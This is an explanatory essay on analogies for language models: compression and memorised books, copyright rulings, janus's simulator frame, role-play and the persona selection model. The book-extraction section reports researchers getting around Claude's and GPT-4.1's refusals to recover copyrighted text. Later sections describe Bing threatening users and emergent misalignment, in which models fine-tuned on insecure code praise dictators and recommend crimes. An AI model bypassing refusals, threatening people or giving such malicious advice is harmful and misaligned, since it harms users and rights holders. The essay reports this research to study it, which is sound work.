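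A tenth of one per cent of 15 trillion tokens is still 15 billion tokens, enough for many whole books. Researchers began to recover such books in 2025, when the experiments in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone can download. *Extracting books from production language models*, by Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), builds on that work and tests whether the same is possible with commercial assistants, whose developers train them to refuse such requests and add filters.

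In August and September 2025 they gave four assistants a short opening from a book and asked them to continue it, then kept asking for more. They counted only long passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. In the best run for each assistant, they recovered the following shares of the first Harry Potter book:

| Assistant | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
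| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, but the researchers had to get around a refusal first with Claude and GPT-4.1. The settings varied between assistants, so the figures can't be used to rank them by how much they have memorised. The researchers mostly chose books that earlier work had found to be heavily memorised, yet most of their attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. All four models are old, so the figures may not hold for their successors.

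A match this long is hard to explain except by memory. Morris and colleagues rightly warn that output alone doesn't prove memorisation, because people can get a language model to output almost any string. But in these experiments, the researchers supplied only the first sentence or two, and the assistant produced the rest.

A few books are exceptions to Chiang's claim that anyone looking for an exact sequence in a model "won't find it". A better version of his analogy would be a picture that is mostly blurred but perfectly sharp in places. Sharpness probably depends on how often a passage is repeated in the training data. Memorizing a passage that appears thousands of times lowers the loss each time, so it justifies using more of the model's limited space than memorizing a passage that appears once.

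### Invented facts and learned rules

The blurry JPEG analogy explains some errors well. If a model has little room for rare facts, it should make up the birthplace of an obscure engineer more often than that of a president, and the made-up birthplace should look just as convincing. Anyone can check both predictions against a reference work. But a photocopier's mistake is fixed in the stored file and comes out the same every time, while a model that lacks a fact may give a different birthplace on each run. Repeating the question can therefore reveal a gap that one confident answer would not. Post-training can also teach an assistant to answer "I don't know", and a JPEG has no equivalent.

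Chiang ends by asking what use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original. That is a fair question about the weights alone, but less so about a product that can search the web and use the model to read the original.

The analogy works less well for text that was never on the web. Opening a JPEG shows only the picture that somebody saved, but a language model can continue a letter to a landlord about a leak that happened this morning. GenLaw's *Metaphors*, part of a project on generative AI and law, notes that a search engine looks up entries in a database, whereas a language model has no direct access to its training data and works only from its weights, and suggests thinking of the output as a noisy version of the data. That description fits an answer about the French Revolution better than it fits the letter, because the training data contains no original of the letter.

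The idea of a copy doesn't fit a language model, but a model can produce new text and still be a compression program. Delétang and colleagues show that even gzip can generate data, because any code length l can be converted to a probability of 2⁻ˡ, and a program can then sample from those probabilities.

Very good compression can also require learning the rule behind the data. Chiang himself illustrates this with a file containing a million worked examples of arithmetic. The best way to compress the file is to write a calculator, which can reproduce every answer in it and do any other sum as well. The code-length formula gives about 17 bits for the sum of two random five-digit numbers if the model can't add, so the answers to a million additions take about 17 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network would need nearly five million parameters to memorise them. The rule for addition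 takes the same small amount of space whether there are a million sums or a billion, and a model that has learned it needs almost no additional bits for the answers.

Chiang doubted that language models learn such rules. GPT-3 could usually add two-digit numbers but got only 10% of sums right with five-digit numbers, and its mistakes suggested that it wasn't carrying the 1. He concluded that it had a superficial approximation of arithmetic. That was a reasonable reading of a model from 2020, but it doesn't hold for prediction in general, since Othello-GPT learned to track the board. People who compare a model to a simulator think of such learned rules as something close to a physics of text.

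Saving a JPEG over and over makes it worse, so Chiang predicted that OpenAI would try to keep machine-written text out of GPT-4's training data. If models ever produced text good enough to train new models, he wrote, the comparison with lossy compression would no longer hold. Reward training now does something similar, because a model learns from those of its own answers that pass a check. The check adds information that wasn't in the answers, whereas resaving a photograph adds none. So by Chiang's test, the analogy has already weakened for mathematics and code. It remains much stronger for the obscure engineer's birthplace, which practice can't recover if the weights don't contain it.

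### Do the weights contain a copy?

The comparison matters in copyright law because the owners of a work have the right to control copying. If a model's weights contain a copy, a company may infringe that right by storing or distributing them, even if its filters never let a user see the work. If the weights don't contain a copy, the owners have to base their claim on what happened during training or on what the product shows users.

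In November 2025, courts in Munich and London gave opposite answers within a week of each other. In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics, and ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them when asked questions as simple as "What are the lyrics to" a named song. OpenAI replied that its models store statistical patterns rather than particular texts. BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* reports that OpenAI also argued that a model produces only probabilities, which a separate step involving chance turns into text.

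The court ruled largely for GEMA. It held that a work can be fixed in a model as probability values, and that this counts as a reproduction just as any other technical form does. GEMA didn't have to show where in the weights a lyric was, because simple questions produced the lyrics in recognisable form.

Code length helps to assess OpenAI's argument about probabilities. If a model has learned only the general patterns of the language, at 2.5 bits per token, a 300-token lyric takes 750 bits to encode, and the chance of drawing it at random is negligible. If the model instead assigns each correct token a probability of 0.999 when given the title, the whole lyric takes less than half a bit, and sampling will reproduce it word for word about three times in four. The model still produces only probabilities, but for this lyric there is almost no practical difference between storing probabilities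 and storing the text. The difference is real for most of the training text, and the Munich judgment covers only the nine lyrics.

In the London case, the picture agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its main claims during the trial, partly because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom and partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images (BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion* describes both sides' arguments). Its remaining claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge held that an infringing copy must at some point have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, and that the model never had, according to Mondaq's *U.K.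 High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the courts applied different laws to different kinds of model. The Munich judges also saw outputs that matched the nine lyrics, whereas Getty had dropped its claim about outputs before the London judge decided what the model contained. Ahmed and colleagues note a similar gap in the evidence in the two US cases decided by the time they wrote. In both, the court found that training can be fair use within limits, but the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works.

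The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled against Suno, a company whose model generates songs from written descriptions, in another case from GEMA. Suno's system cuts recordings into segments of 10 to 50 milliseconds and deliberately discards detail. The court still found that the model contained copies, and it took up Chiang's comparison by likening the model to MP3 and JPEG files, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*. It also reasoned that the model itself always gives the same result for the same input, and that chance comes in only afterwards, when another program selects from the model's output.

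Comparing a model to an MP3 file shows that a set of numbers can be a copy. An MP3 file contains only numbers and lacks much of the original sound, but it can still infringe copyright in a song. The comparison can't show that a model contains any particular song, because an MP3 file is always a copy of some recording, while a model retains some works almost completely and others hardly at all. Finding out whether a model contains a particular work requires testing the model on that work.

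None of these rulings is final. OpenAI has appealed and says the Munich court misunderstood how its models work, since they don't store copies that anyone can retrieve (Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026)). Suno has also announced an appeal (Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*). In London, the judge gave Getty permission in December 2025 to challenge her finding that the model is not an infringing copy, and the Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). Because Getty abandoned its claims about training and outputs, that appeal can't decide whether either infringes copyright in the United Kingdom.

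## Is it a simulator?

The simulator analogy starts from a language model's ability to continue a new story, which the compressed-copy analogy doesn't explain. It compares the model to a weather forecasting program, which calculates the next state of the weather from the current one and repeats this step for as long as the forecaster likes.

The usual form of the analogy comes from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. The essay was published before ChatGPT came out, after janus had spent many hours generating text with GPT-3. Its argument is about base models and doesn't automatically apply to the assistants people use today, because post-training changes what a model's probabilities represent.

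### Why the older categories fit badly

Before language models worked well, people who worried about advanced AI sorted hypothetical systems by purpose. An agent acts to reach a goal, an oracle answers questions truthfully, a genie carries out commands, and a tool does one particular job. According to janus, GPT-3 can behave like any of these, but none describes it.

People worried most about AI agents, because an agent with almost any goal has reasons to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off. But GPT-3 can write a smuggler planning a border crossing as easily as the officer who catches him. Neither character persists after the scene ends, and nothing in the network's training favours one over the other.

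If GPT-3 is an agent whose single goal is to predict text accurately, it should try to make its own task easier, for instance by steering every story towards clichés. Pre-training doesn't reward such steering, because GPT-3 only predicts text that humans have written, and its predictions don't make later ones easier or harder.

An oracle should give true answers, whereas pre-training rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever the writer put next, true or false. A model that could produce only truths would predict fiction badly. The analogy also suggests separate questions, each with one answer, but GPT-3's output has the same form as its input, so it can write a question, answer it, and use the answer to write another question. janus thought that researchers who tested GPT-3 on lists of questions and answers were underestimating it.

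The genie and tool analogies fit badly for a similar reason. Following instructions is only one of the many patterns in human text, and GPT-3, unlike Google Maps, has no particular job.

The closest analogy is behaviour cloning, in which a program learns a skill from recordings of someone who has it, such as recordings of a pilot moving the controls. GPT-3 also learned from records of human behaviour, but these came from a vast number of people, and most prompts describe situations that don't appear in its training data. The term also suggests that the copy can't be better than the original, a claim janus denied.

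The main evidence for that denial was wrong. janus cited the Decision Transformer, a network that learns from recorded sequences of actions and their rewards, and said it had matched the best results in its field after training on random behaviour. A researcher who had run such experiments corrected this in the comments. The original paper used random data only in a toy example. On a standard set of simulated movement tasks, the network trained on random data performed 4% as well as it did with expert data.

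Othello-GPT helps to explain the gap. It learned which moves are legal from random games, because every game obeyed the rules, but random games contain little information about how to win. A model can learn how a world works from aimless behaviour without learning to act well in it. Human text contains much skilled work, so a language model might still outdo individual writers, but the Decision Transformer doesn't support that claim.

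### Matching the data and moving the text forward

The category that janus proposed combines a training objective, to match the data, with a rule that moves a text forward in time.

The usual loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. Suppose that a certain opening continues with "rain" 70% of the time and "sun" 30%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of

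−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61

If writers continue a sentence with "rain" seven times in ten and "sun" three times in ten, a model that gives "rain" a probability of 0.99 and "sun" 0.01 has an average loss of about 1.39, even though it ranks the more common word first. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the writers' frequencies, 0.7 and 0.3. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Sampling from the model with the lowest loss produces "sun" three times in ten, as the writers did, whereas a system designed to be right as often as possible would always choose "rain".

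The rule for moving forward is the sampling loop. If the text so far is the state, one step is:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → draw xₙ₊₁ from p( · | x₁, …, xₙ) → (x₁, …, xₙ, xₙ₊₁)

A program that simulates the solar system has the same structure. It takes the positions and speeds of the planets, applies a rule to find where they will be a moment later, and starts again from there. The language model's rule involves chance, and the model learns it from examples during training, whereas an astronomer writes the law of gravity into the program.

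janus compares the network to the laws of physics and the contents of the text to the things that obey them. The Game of Life, a mathematical toy, is a simpler case. It consists of a grid of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule that determines every cell's next state from its neighbours. One small pattern, the glider, crawls across the grid. The rule doesn't mention gliders, and it applies equally to patterns that stay put or die out. In janus's vocabulary, the rule is the simulator and the glider is a simulacrum (plural simulacra). In a language model, the simulacra are whatever appears in the generated text, such as a character, a quarrel or a storm.

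This vocabulary separates three of the four things that people call a language model. The weights supply the rule, the sampling process is the simulation, and the character is a simulacrum. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student and not to the laws of physics, since another student can pass under the same laws. janus similarly cautions against concluding from a wrong answer that GPT-3 lacks the knowledge, because a different prompt may produce a character who answers correctly.

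Physics and language models differ, however, in where the knowledge is. The laws of physics contain no facts about Rwanda, and a student who knows some has them in her brain, which is part of the state. A prompt may be only one line long, so most of the facts in a model's answer have to come from the weights, which correspond to the laws. janus accepts that laws and states play different roles in the two cases. Overlooking this difference leads people to wrongly blame every failure on the prompt. A model can't reliably give an engineer's birthplace if it is in neither the weights nor the prompt.

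### Which characters can a predictor produce?

The orthogonality thesis, an older idea in AI safety, is that an agent's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. janus adds the assumption that agents are predictable in principle and concludes that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, pursuing them with any degree of skill up to the model's own ability. janus calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis.

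The limit only caps how skilled a character can be. A model that predicts chess well can continue a beginner's game with a beginner's mistakes, but one that predicts chess badly can't continue a grandmaster's game at a grandmaster's standard. Better prediction therefore makes more kinds of character possible, including dangerous ones, rather than making every character cleverer or kinder.

The model's predictions may also work against the character it is writing. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) gives the example of a hero. Stories about heroes usually contain enemies, so a good predictor will supply some, though the hero would be better off without them.

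The thesis covers what a predictor can simulate, but not which characters a particular prompt will produce or how often. It also depends on the assumption that training has produced a network that predicts, when a network could score well in training and behave differently elsewhere. janus states this assumption, but readers who are reassured by the idea that the network itself has no goals sometimes leave it out.

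### A parallel argument from experiments

Andreas (2022) makes a similar case in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He claims that a model predicting text sometimes forms partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence what it generates.

Andreas's simplest experiment uses an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, a third believe another set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article contains ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles to predict what came next. If it had learned only how common each statement was in the whole encyclopedia, nearly all the articles it generated would have mixed the two sets.

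Of the network's articles, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only an author who believed everything. Halfway through an article, a simple probe could identify the type of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. So although the network had no consistent view of the encyclopedia's world, it could write like an author with one when put in the right state.

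Andreas finds signs of the same thing in models of real language. In one experiment, researchers edited a network's representation of a beaker so that the beaker was empty, and the network then never generated an instruction to pour it out. But he stresses that such experiments reveal narrow pieces of a belief or intention, useful for particular tasks, not a general representation of a person's mind.

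### Why a misspelling can lower the quality of an answer

If a model infers who is likely to be writing, small details of a prompt can change the quality of its answers. Suppose it initially considers an expert and a novice equally likely. A misspelling could then make the novice more likely and the answer worse.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the misspelling | 0.5 | 0.5 |
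| Probability of the misspelling from this writer | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| The two multiplied | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability after the misspelling | 17% | 83% |
| Chance that this writer answers correctly | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The novice's new probability is 0.05 / (0.01 + 0.05), or 83%. The expected rate of correct answers is the average of the two writers' rates, weighted by how likely each writer is:

before: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%

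after: 0.17 × 0.9 + 0.83 × 0.4 ≈ 48%

The weights haven't changed, and the model can still produce the expert's answer, but it is less likely to because the text now looks more like a novice's. A second misspelling would raise the novice's probability to 96% and lower the expected rate to 42%. Correct spelling is much weaker evidence, because both writers spell most words correctly. If the expert avoids such a misspelling with probability 0.98 each time and the novice with probability 0.90, it takes about nineteen correct spellings in a row to cancel one mistake.

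The model's own output counts as evidence too. Suppose it starts with even odds between the expert, who gives a wrong answer with probability 0.1, and the novice, who gives one with probability 0.6. If it draws a wrong answer, the novice becomes 86% likely. The next answer then has only a 47% chance of being right, so one unlucky draw can make the rest of the conversation worse.

To keep its loss low on text by both kinds of writer, a real network only has to produce probabilities close to the ones this calculation gives, so it needn't contain a variable that means "novice".

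An experiment Andreas describes provides some evidence of the effect. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. After a standard prompt, a model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully about them, the figure rose to 58%. After a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions, so they must have changed how the model used what it had already learned.

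*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) studied Alpaca, a model already trained to follow instructions. A probe could predict from the model's activations whether an answer would be true before the model began generating it. This could mean that Alpaca selects a kind of speaker to simulate while it processes the question, or that it is more accurate on some topics than others. The paper also reports that training on true answers made the model more truthful on unrelated questions, which is harder to explain by differences between topics.

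*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) placed ten questions, with answers of varying truthfulness, before a new question. After untruthful answers, GPT-4 was much less consistently truthful, but its mean score changed little, so the average can hide the effect. With many more untruthful examples, GPT-4 began to follow them, but the other models didn't. Prompts can also help in ways that have little to do with who is writing, for example by showing the required format or leaving room for intermediate steps.

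### Two readings of the claim

People on LessWrong have disagreed for years about what it means to call GPT-3 a simulator. Some take it to mean that sampling from the network is a simulation whose state is the text. Others take it to mean that the network contains a simulation of the world that produced the text, including the writer's thoughts and surroundings, and uses that simulation to predict the next token.

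Bereska and Gavves adopt the second reading in their "simulator hypothesis", which holds that a model optimised strongly enough to predict text will simulate the causes of the text. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, also treats simulators as having internal representations of possible states of real systems. The original essay encourages both readings because it treats the text as something that evolves but also describes training as a way to reverse-engineer the physics behind it. In a later comment, janus wrote that the essay makes mostly obvious claims and that people who found it controversial had mostly misunderstood it.

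To support the reading about text, researchers have to compare a model's output with human writing, but they don't need to look inside the network. The sampling loop guarantees that the text moves forward step by step, but not that it resembles anything people write, especially after an unusual opening.

Critics object that this reading is too broad, because any program that works in steps would count as a simulator. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, also moves a chess position forward. The reply on LessWrong was that AlphaZero lacks the objective of matching data, which is the other half of the proposal. A good text predictor given the first twenty moves of a game by world champion Magnus Carlsen should try to continue as he would, whereas AlphaZero would play whatever it rated best. The weaker reading is therefore useful for predicting how a base model will behave. You can ask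 what kind of document the prompt probably comes from, and then how such a document would continue.

To show that a language model simulates a world internally, researchers need evidence from inside the network. They have to find activations that correspond to the state of the world, then show that changing them affects the output as the same change in the world would, and that the network moves from one state to the next by steps that correspond to real ones. *Heads or Tails* (2025) offers a formal criterion along these lines. A system simulates something for an observer if the observer's model of that thing is a causal abstraction of the system. Roughly, this means that the system's detailed states correspond to the simpler states of the observer's model, and that intervening on the system has the result the observer's model predicts.

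Othello-GPT provides the first two kinds of evidence for its board, and the edited beaker provides them for a single property. Neither result shows that the network simulates a world step by step. Othello-GPT's many narrow rules may track the board without replaying the game, so a network can keep track of a situation without simulating it.

A LessWrong reader's chess experiment shows how much the two readings can differ. He gave GPT-3 the moves 1.e4 c5 2.d4 cxd4, and it continued the game to move 37 in convincing notation. He noticed illegal moves towards the end, but the first is Black's thirteenth move, which puts the queen on a square occupied by Black's own bishop. The result is a fair imitation of a chess record, but it is mixed evidence of a board inside the network. The ten legal moves it generated for each side suggest that the network kept some record of the position, which then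 failed.

### Can prediction be harder than writing?

The simulator analogy can lead people to conclude that a model of human writing can't become more capable than a human writer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, argued against this conclusion and the word "simulator". He points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it.

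One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. A person can choose 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8,633, 89, 97". A model that has read only "8,633" has to factor it to predict the rest. With much larger primes, the person can still multiply them easily, but no known method can factor the product on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

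Human mistakes are another example, because a person makes them without trying, but a predictor has to know that person well enough to anticipate them. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can guess somebody's errors and play them on stage without being equally prone to error herself. The network also has a fixed number of steps per token to predict passages that took their writers hours. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if a network trained on this harder task ended up thinking like a human.

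The prime number example is a serious problem for the claim that networks predict by simulating the writer. The writer knew the primes before the product, so replaying the writer's thoughts won't help a model that has only the product. The model has to find the primes another way or fail. The example doesn't affect the claim about text, which allows the network to compute its probabilities by any method. The original essay doesn't limit the network to human ability either, since janus also expected a good enough predictor to surpass the people it learned from.

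Critics on LessWrong accepted that training continues to reward improvement beyond human ability, but thought the title went further than the argument, since the training task alone doesn't settle how the network works. We also can't infer much about how close a real network will get to a perfect score from how hard that score is to reach. GPT-3, for example, doesn't factor large numbers. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people are predictors at one level of description, because their brains predict what their senses will report next, but that this doesn't settle how they think about anything else.

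### One simulation or many possible writers?

A second critic, Greenblatt (2023), thinks people should drop "simulator" and speak only of predictors. In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, he objects that the word suggests a single simulated world with a particular person in it. His example is a prompt that begins like a New York news report and says somebody saw John McCain, the US senator, working behind the bar of a seedy nightclub. From a few samples, he estimated that an OpenAI model assigned about a 90% probability to the text coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The model could hardly have identified which *Onion* writer was responsible, or the date. Its next-token probabilities combine all the possibilities.

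The same is true of the expert and the novice. After the misspelling, the probabilities are a mixture of the two, with 83% of the weight on the novice, so running the same prompt many times should produce some expert answers and many poor ones. Defenders of the analogy replied that they had always meant a range of possible worlds, which narrows as the text grows. Greenblatt agreed that this was the correct interpretation of the essay but said it wasn't what people normally mean by a simulation.

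A deeper cause of the uncertainty, which janus also raised, is that text leaves out most of what produced it. In physics, a complete description of the present is enough to calculate what happens next, or at least the probabilities, without knowing the past. Mathematicians call this the Markov property. A text has it only trivially, because its "present" includes everything written so far. Even then, the text may omit facts that will determine the next sentence, such as whether a person who says "I'm fine" is contented or furious.

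This matters little if the simulation is only of text. A model can leave details open until the text requires them, just as a novelist can wait to choose the wallpaper until a character looks at it. It matters much more for the idea that the model contains an internal world, because even an excellent predictor would have to keep track of many incompatible worlds or use some summary of them.

Greenblatt's other objection is that a model can predict human text well and still generate text badly. He imagines adding a token that never occurs in human text to the vocabulary, and altering a model to give it a probability of 1% at every step. This raises the loss by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, which is tiny compared with the largest GPT-3 model's loss of 1.73. But the chance that the token appears in 1,000 generated tokens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. After generating it, the model could do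 anything without affecting its loss on human text, because the token never appears there.

Ordinary training would push that 1% towards zero, so the example shows only that the fault is possible, not that it is likely. In practice, base models do often fall into repetitive loops that are very rare in human writing, though Greenblatt isn't sure his argument explains them. A network in use continues its own text, so small errors can lead it into kinds of text it has never encountered. A low loss therefore doesn't show that a model simulates human writing well over many pages, and researchers have to test long samples to find out.

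Some researchers have adopted "predictor" for reasons like these. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a series of posts on the safety of such systems, uses the word deliberately, according to a comment one of its writers left under Greenblatt's post. But "predictor" comes with no separate term for the character in the text, so it is easy to slip back into the mistake of asking whether the model is an agent that wants to predict well.

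### From base models to assistants

Some of the original argument doesn't fit newer models. A commenter on LessWrong noted that janus's reasons for rejecting the oracle no longer apply to ChatGPT, because its developers trained it to answer questions. Bereska and Gavves use "GPT" only for the base model, so they don't count GPT-4 as a GPT. Petillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025), in *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning*, treat tool, agent and simulator as different ways of looking at a model and discuss how the training method might affect which one fits. *Represented but misread* (2026) notes that a suitable prompt can get a base model to do much of what a post-trained one does, so the simulator view of base models may still explain part of an assistant's behaviour.

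Deployed models seem limited as simulators of particular people. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested six commercial models by giving them about 2,100 words of an author's reviews and asking for a new review, on another subject, in the same style. For four of the six, a computer analysis of style largely separated the imitations from the author's own reviews. More elaborate instructions didn't consistently help. An author was easier to imitate when their reviews resembled one another, as one would expect if a model has to infer the writer from a small sample. The experiment compared only post-trained models, so it doesn't show whether a base model would have done better.

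## Is the assistant a character that the model plays?

A base model will continue any kind of document, in any voice, but people who use ChatGPT or Claude nearly always meet the same polite, knowledgeable speaker. One way to extend the simulator analogy to these products is to treat this speaker as one of the many characters the model can write, and to say that training has made it the usual one.

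In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as playing a character so that they can use words like "believes" and "wants" without claiming that the network believes or wants anything. The words apply to the character, just as people say that Hamlet suspects his uncle without attributing suspicion to the printed play.

The hidden passage that introduces a chatbot only sketches its character, and the conversation fills in the rest and can override the sketch. In February 2023 Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, and users soon reported that it threatened them or declared its love for them. Shanahan and colleagues point to characters in the training data, such as the rejected lover and the rogue AI that attacks people to protect itself. When a conversation starts to resemble a story about one of these characters,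 the model continues the story. On this account, a chatbot's threats don't reveal its real personality, because it is "role-play all the way down". They acknowledge that this is little comfort if the system can send emails, since a threat written in character still reaches a real person.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who knows the part before the play begins. They illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. A chatbot in the answering role generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, and chooses an object only when it has to name one.

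Suppose the answers so far leave three possible objects, a teapot, a saucepan and a kettle, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the player gives up, the chatbot will name the teapot half the time. If the player then regenerates that reply, the chance that the chatbot names a different object is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or 62%. A person who had been thinking of a teapot would say "teapot" both times.

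Shanahan and colleagues call the remaining possibilities a superposition, a term from quantum physics that here means a probability distribution. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a web application for students. It compares the chatbot's behaviour to the physicist John Wheeler's version of the game, in which the people answering haven't agreed on an object and only have to keep their answers consistent.

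Like the object in the guessing game, the character isn't fixed at the start, and the conversation narrows it down. But a model can settle its choice early by writing it down. Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a chatbot could record its object in notes the player doesn't see. Many current assistants write out private reasoning before they reply. If the software keeps that reasoning in the text the model reads on later turns, the assistant can commit to an object, such as a teapot, on the first turn.

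Their paper is about base models given a suitable introductory prompt, and it does not cover training by reward. Applying the idea to today's products requires an explanation of how post-training affects the range of characters the model can play.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an answer in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and their theory supports the company's practice of writing a detailed description of the character it wants Claude to have. They say the general idea isn't new and that they don't know how complete their theory is.

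According to the theory, a network learns during pre-training to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and robots. Post-training then refines one of them, called the Assistant. Users mostly interact with the Assistant, and its traits largely determine how the product behaves.

Claude models have sometimes talked as if they were human, as a character based on human writing might. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded this behaviour. But the parrot analogy explains these cases equally well.

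The theory becomes more useful when it predicts the effects of training. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to answer prompt x with reply y will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer x that way. The reasoning is the same as in the case of the expert and the novice, except that a misspelling affects one conversation, while training changes the weights and so affects every later conversation.

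### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security holes that nobody had asked for. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" here means malicious, or encouraging harm or crime, and "emergent" means that nobody directly trained the model to behave this way.

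The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The model still gave acceptable answers most of the time.

Their most informative result came from a control experiment that kept almost exactly the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code as material for a security course. After training on these examples, the model showed very little broad misalignment.

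Some invented numbers show why the persona selection model predicts this. Suppose a malicious programmer adds an unrequested security hole in 60% of tasks, and a conscientious one does so by accident in 2%. Each example with such a hole then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 30. If the customer asks for a hole to use in a class, both programmers supply it, say, 95% of the time, so the odds don't change. Marks and colleagues compare this to how children learn to bully if adults praise them for bullying, but learn to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play.

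Nadaf describes a rival explanation, in which the adjustments that help a network write bad code also affect its other behaviour. The control counts against this explanation because the code is nearly the same in both sets of examples. But the control doesn't always give the expected result. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series on both sets. Before training, it gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. Afterwards, the rate was 1.8% to 5.2% with the unrequested security holes and 4.5% to 8.0% with the requested ones, the opposite of what the character theory predicts. The expected difference did appear in the first adjustment to the weights, which pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when nobody had asked for the holes. In a model of this size, the effect of the request is evidently too weak to show up reliably in its answers.

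### Finding personas inside the network

If post-training selects a character that already exists, researchers should be able to find that character in the network's activations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for one and reported their results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. It had learned 2.1 million features from text like GPT-4o's pre-training data.

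They compared the activity of these features before and after training GPT-4o on bad code or bad advice and selected 1,000 that had become more active. They then strengthened each one in the ordinary GPT-4o to see whether it caused misalignment, and kept the ten with the greatest effect. In ordinary web text, the strongest of the ten responded mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations made the model write like a cartoonish villain, while subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm, which makes sense given that the models were trained to give bad answers.

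Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so the broad misalignment is easier to explain if the reward strengthened something the network had already learned. The misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers after training on only 120 examples of secure code.

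In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of search in four models that anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature in a normal model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

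A simpler method gives a persona vector, which represents a single trait. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers can compute one automatically from a description of the trait in plain language. They collect activations from replies that show the trait and from replies that don't, and subtract the averages:

v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

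Researchers can strengthen or weaken a trait by adding αv to the model's activations h, where v is the vector for that trait and α is a positive or negative number. Marks and colleagues cite Chen and others (2025), who found such vectors for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Instructions in a prompt and further training both moved a model along the same vectors, which supports the comparison between training and evidence in a prompt about who is speaking.

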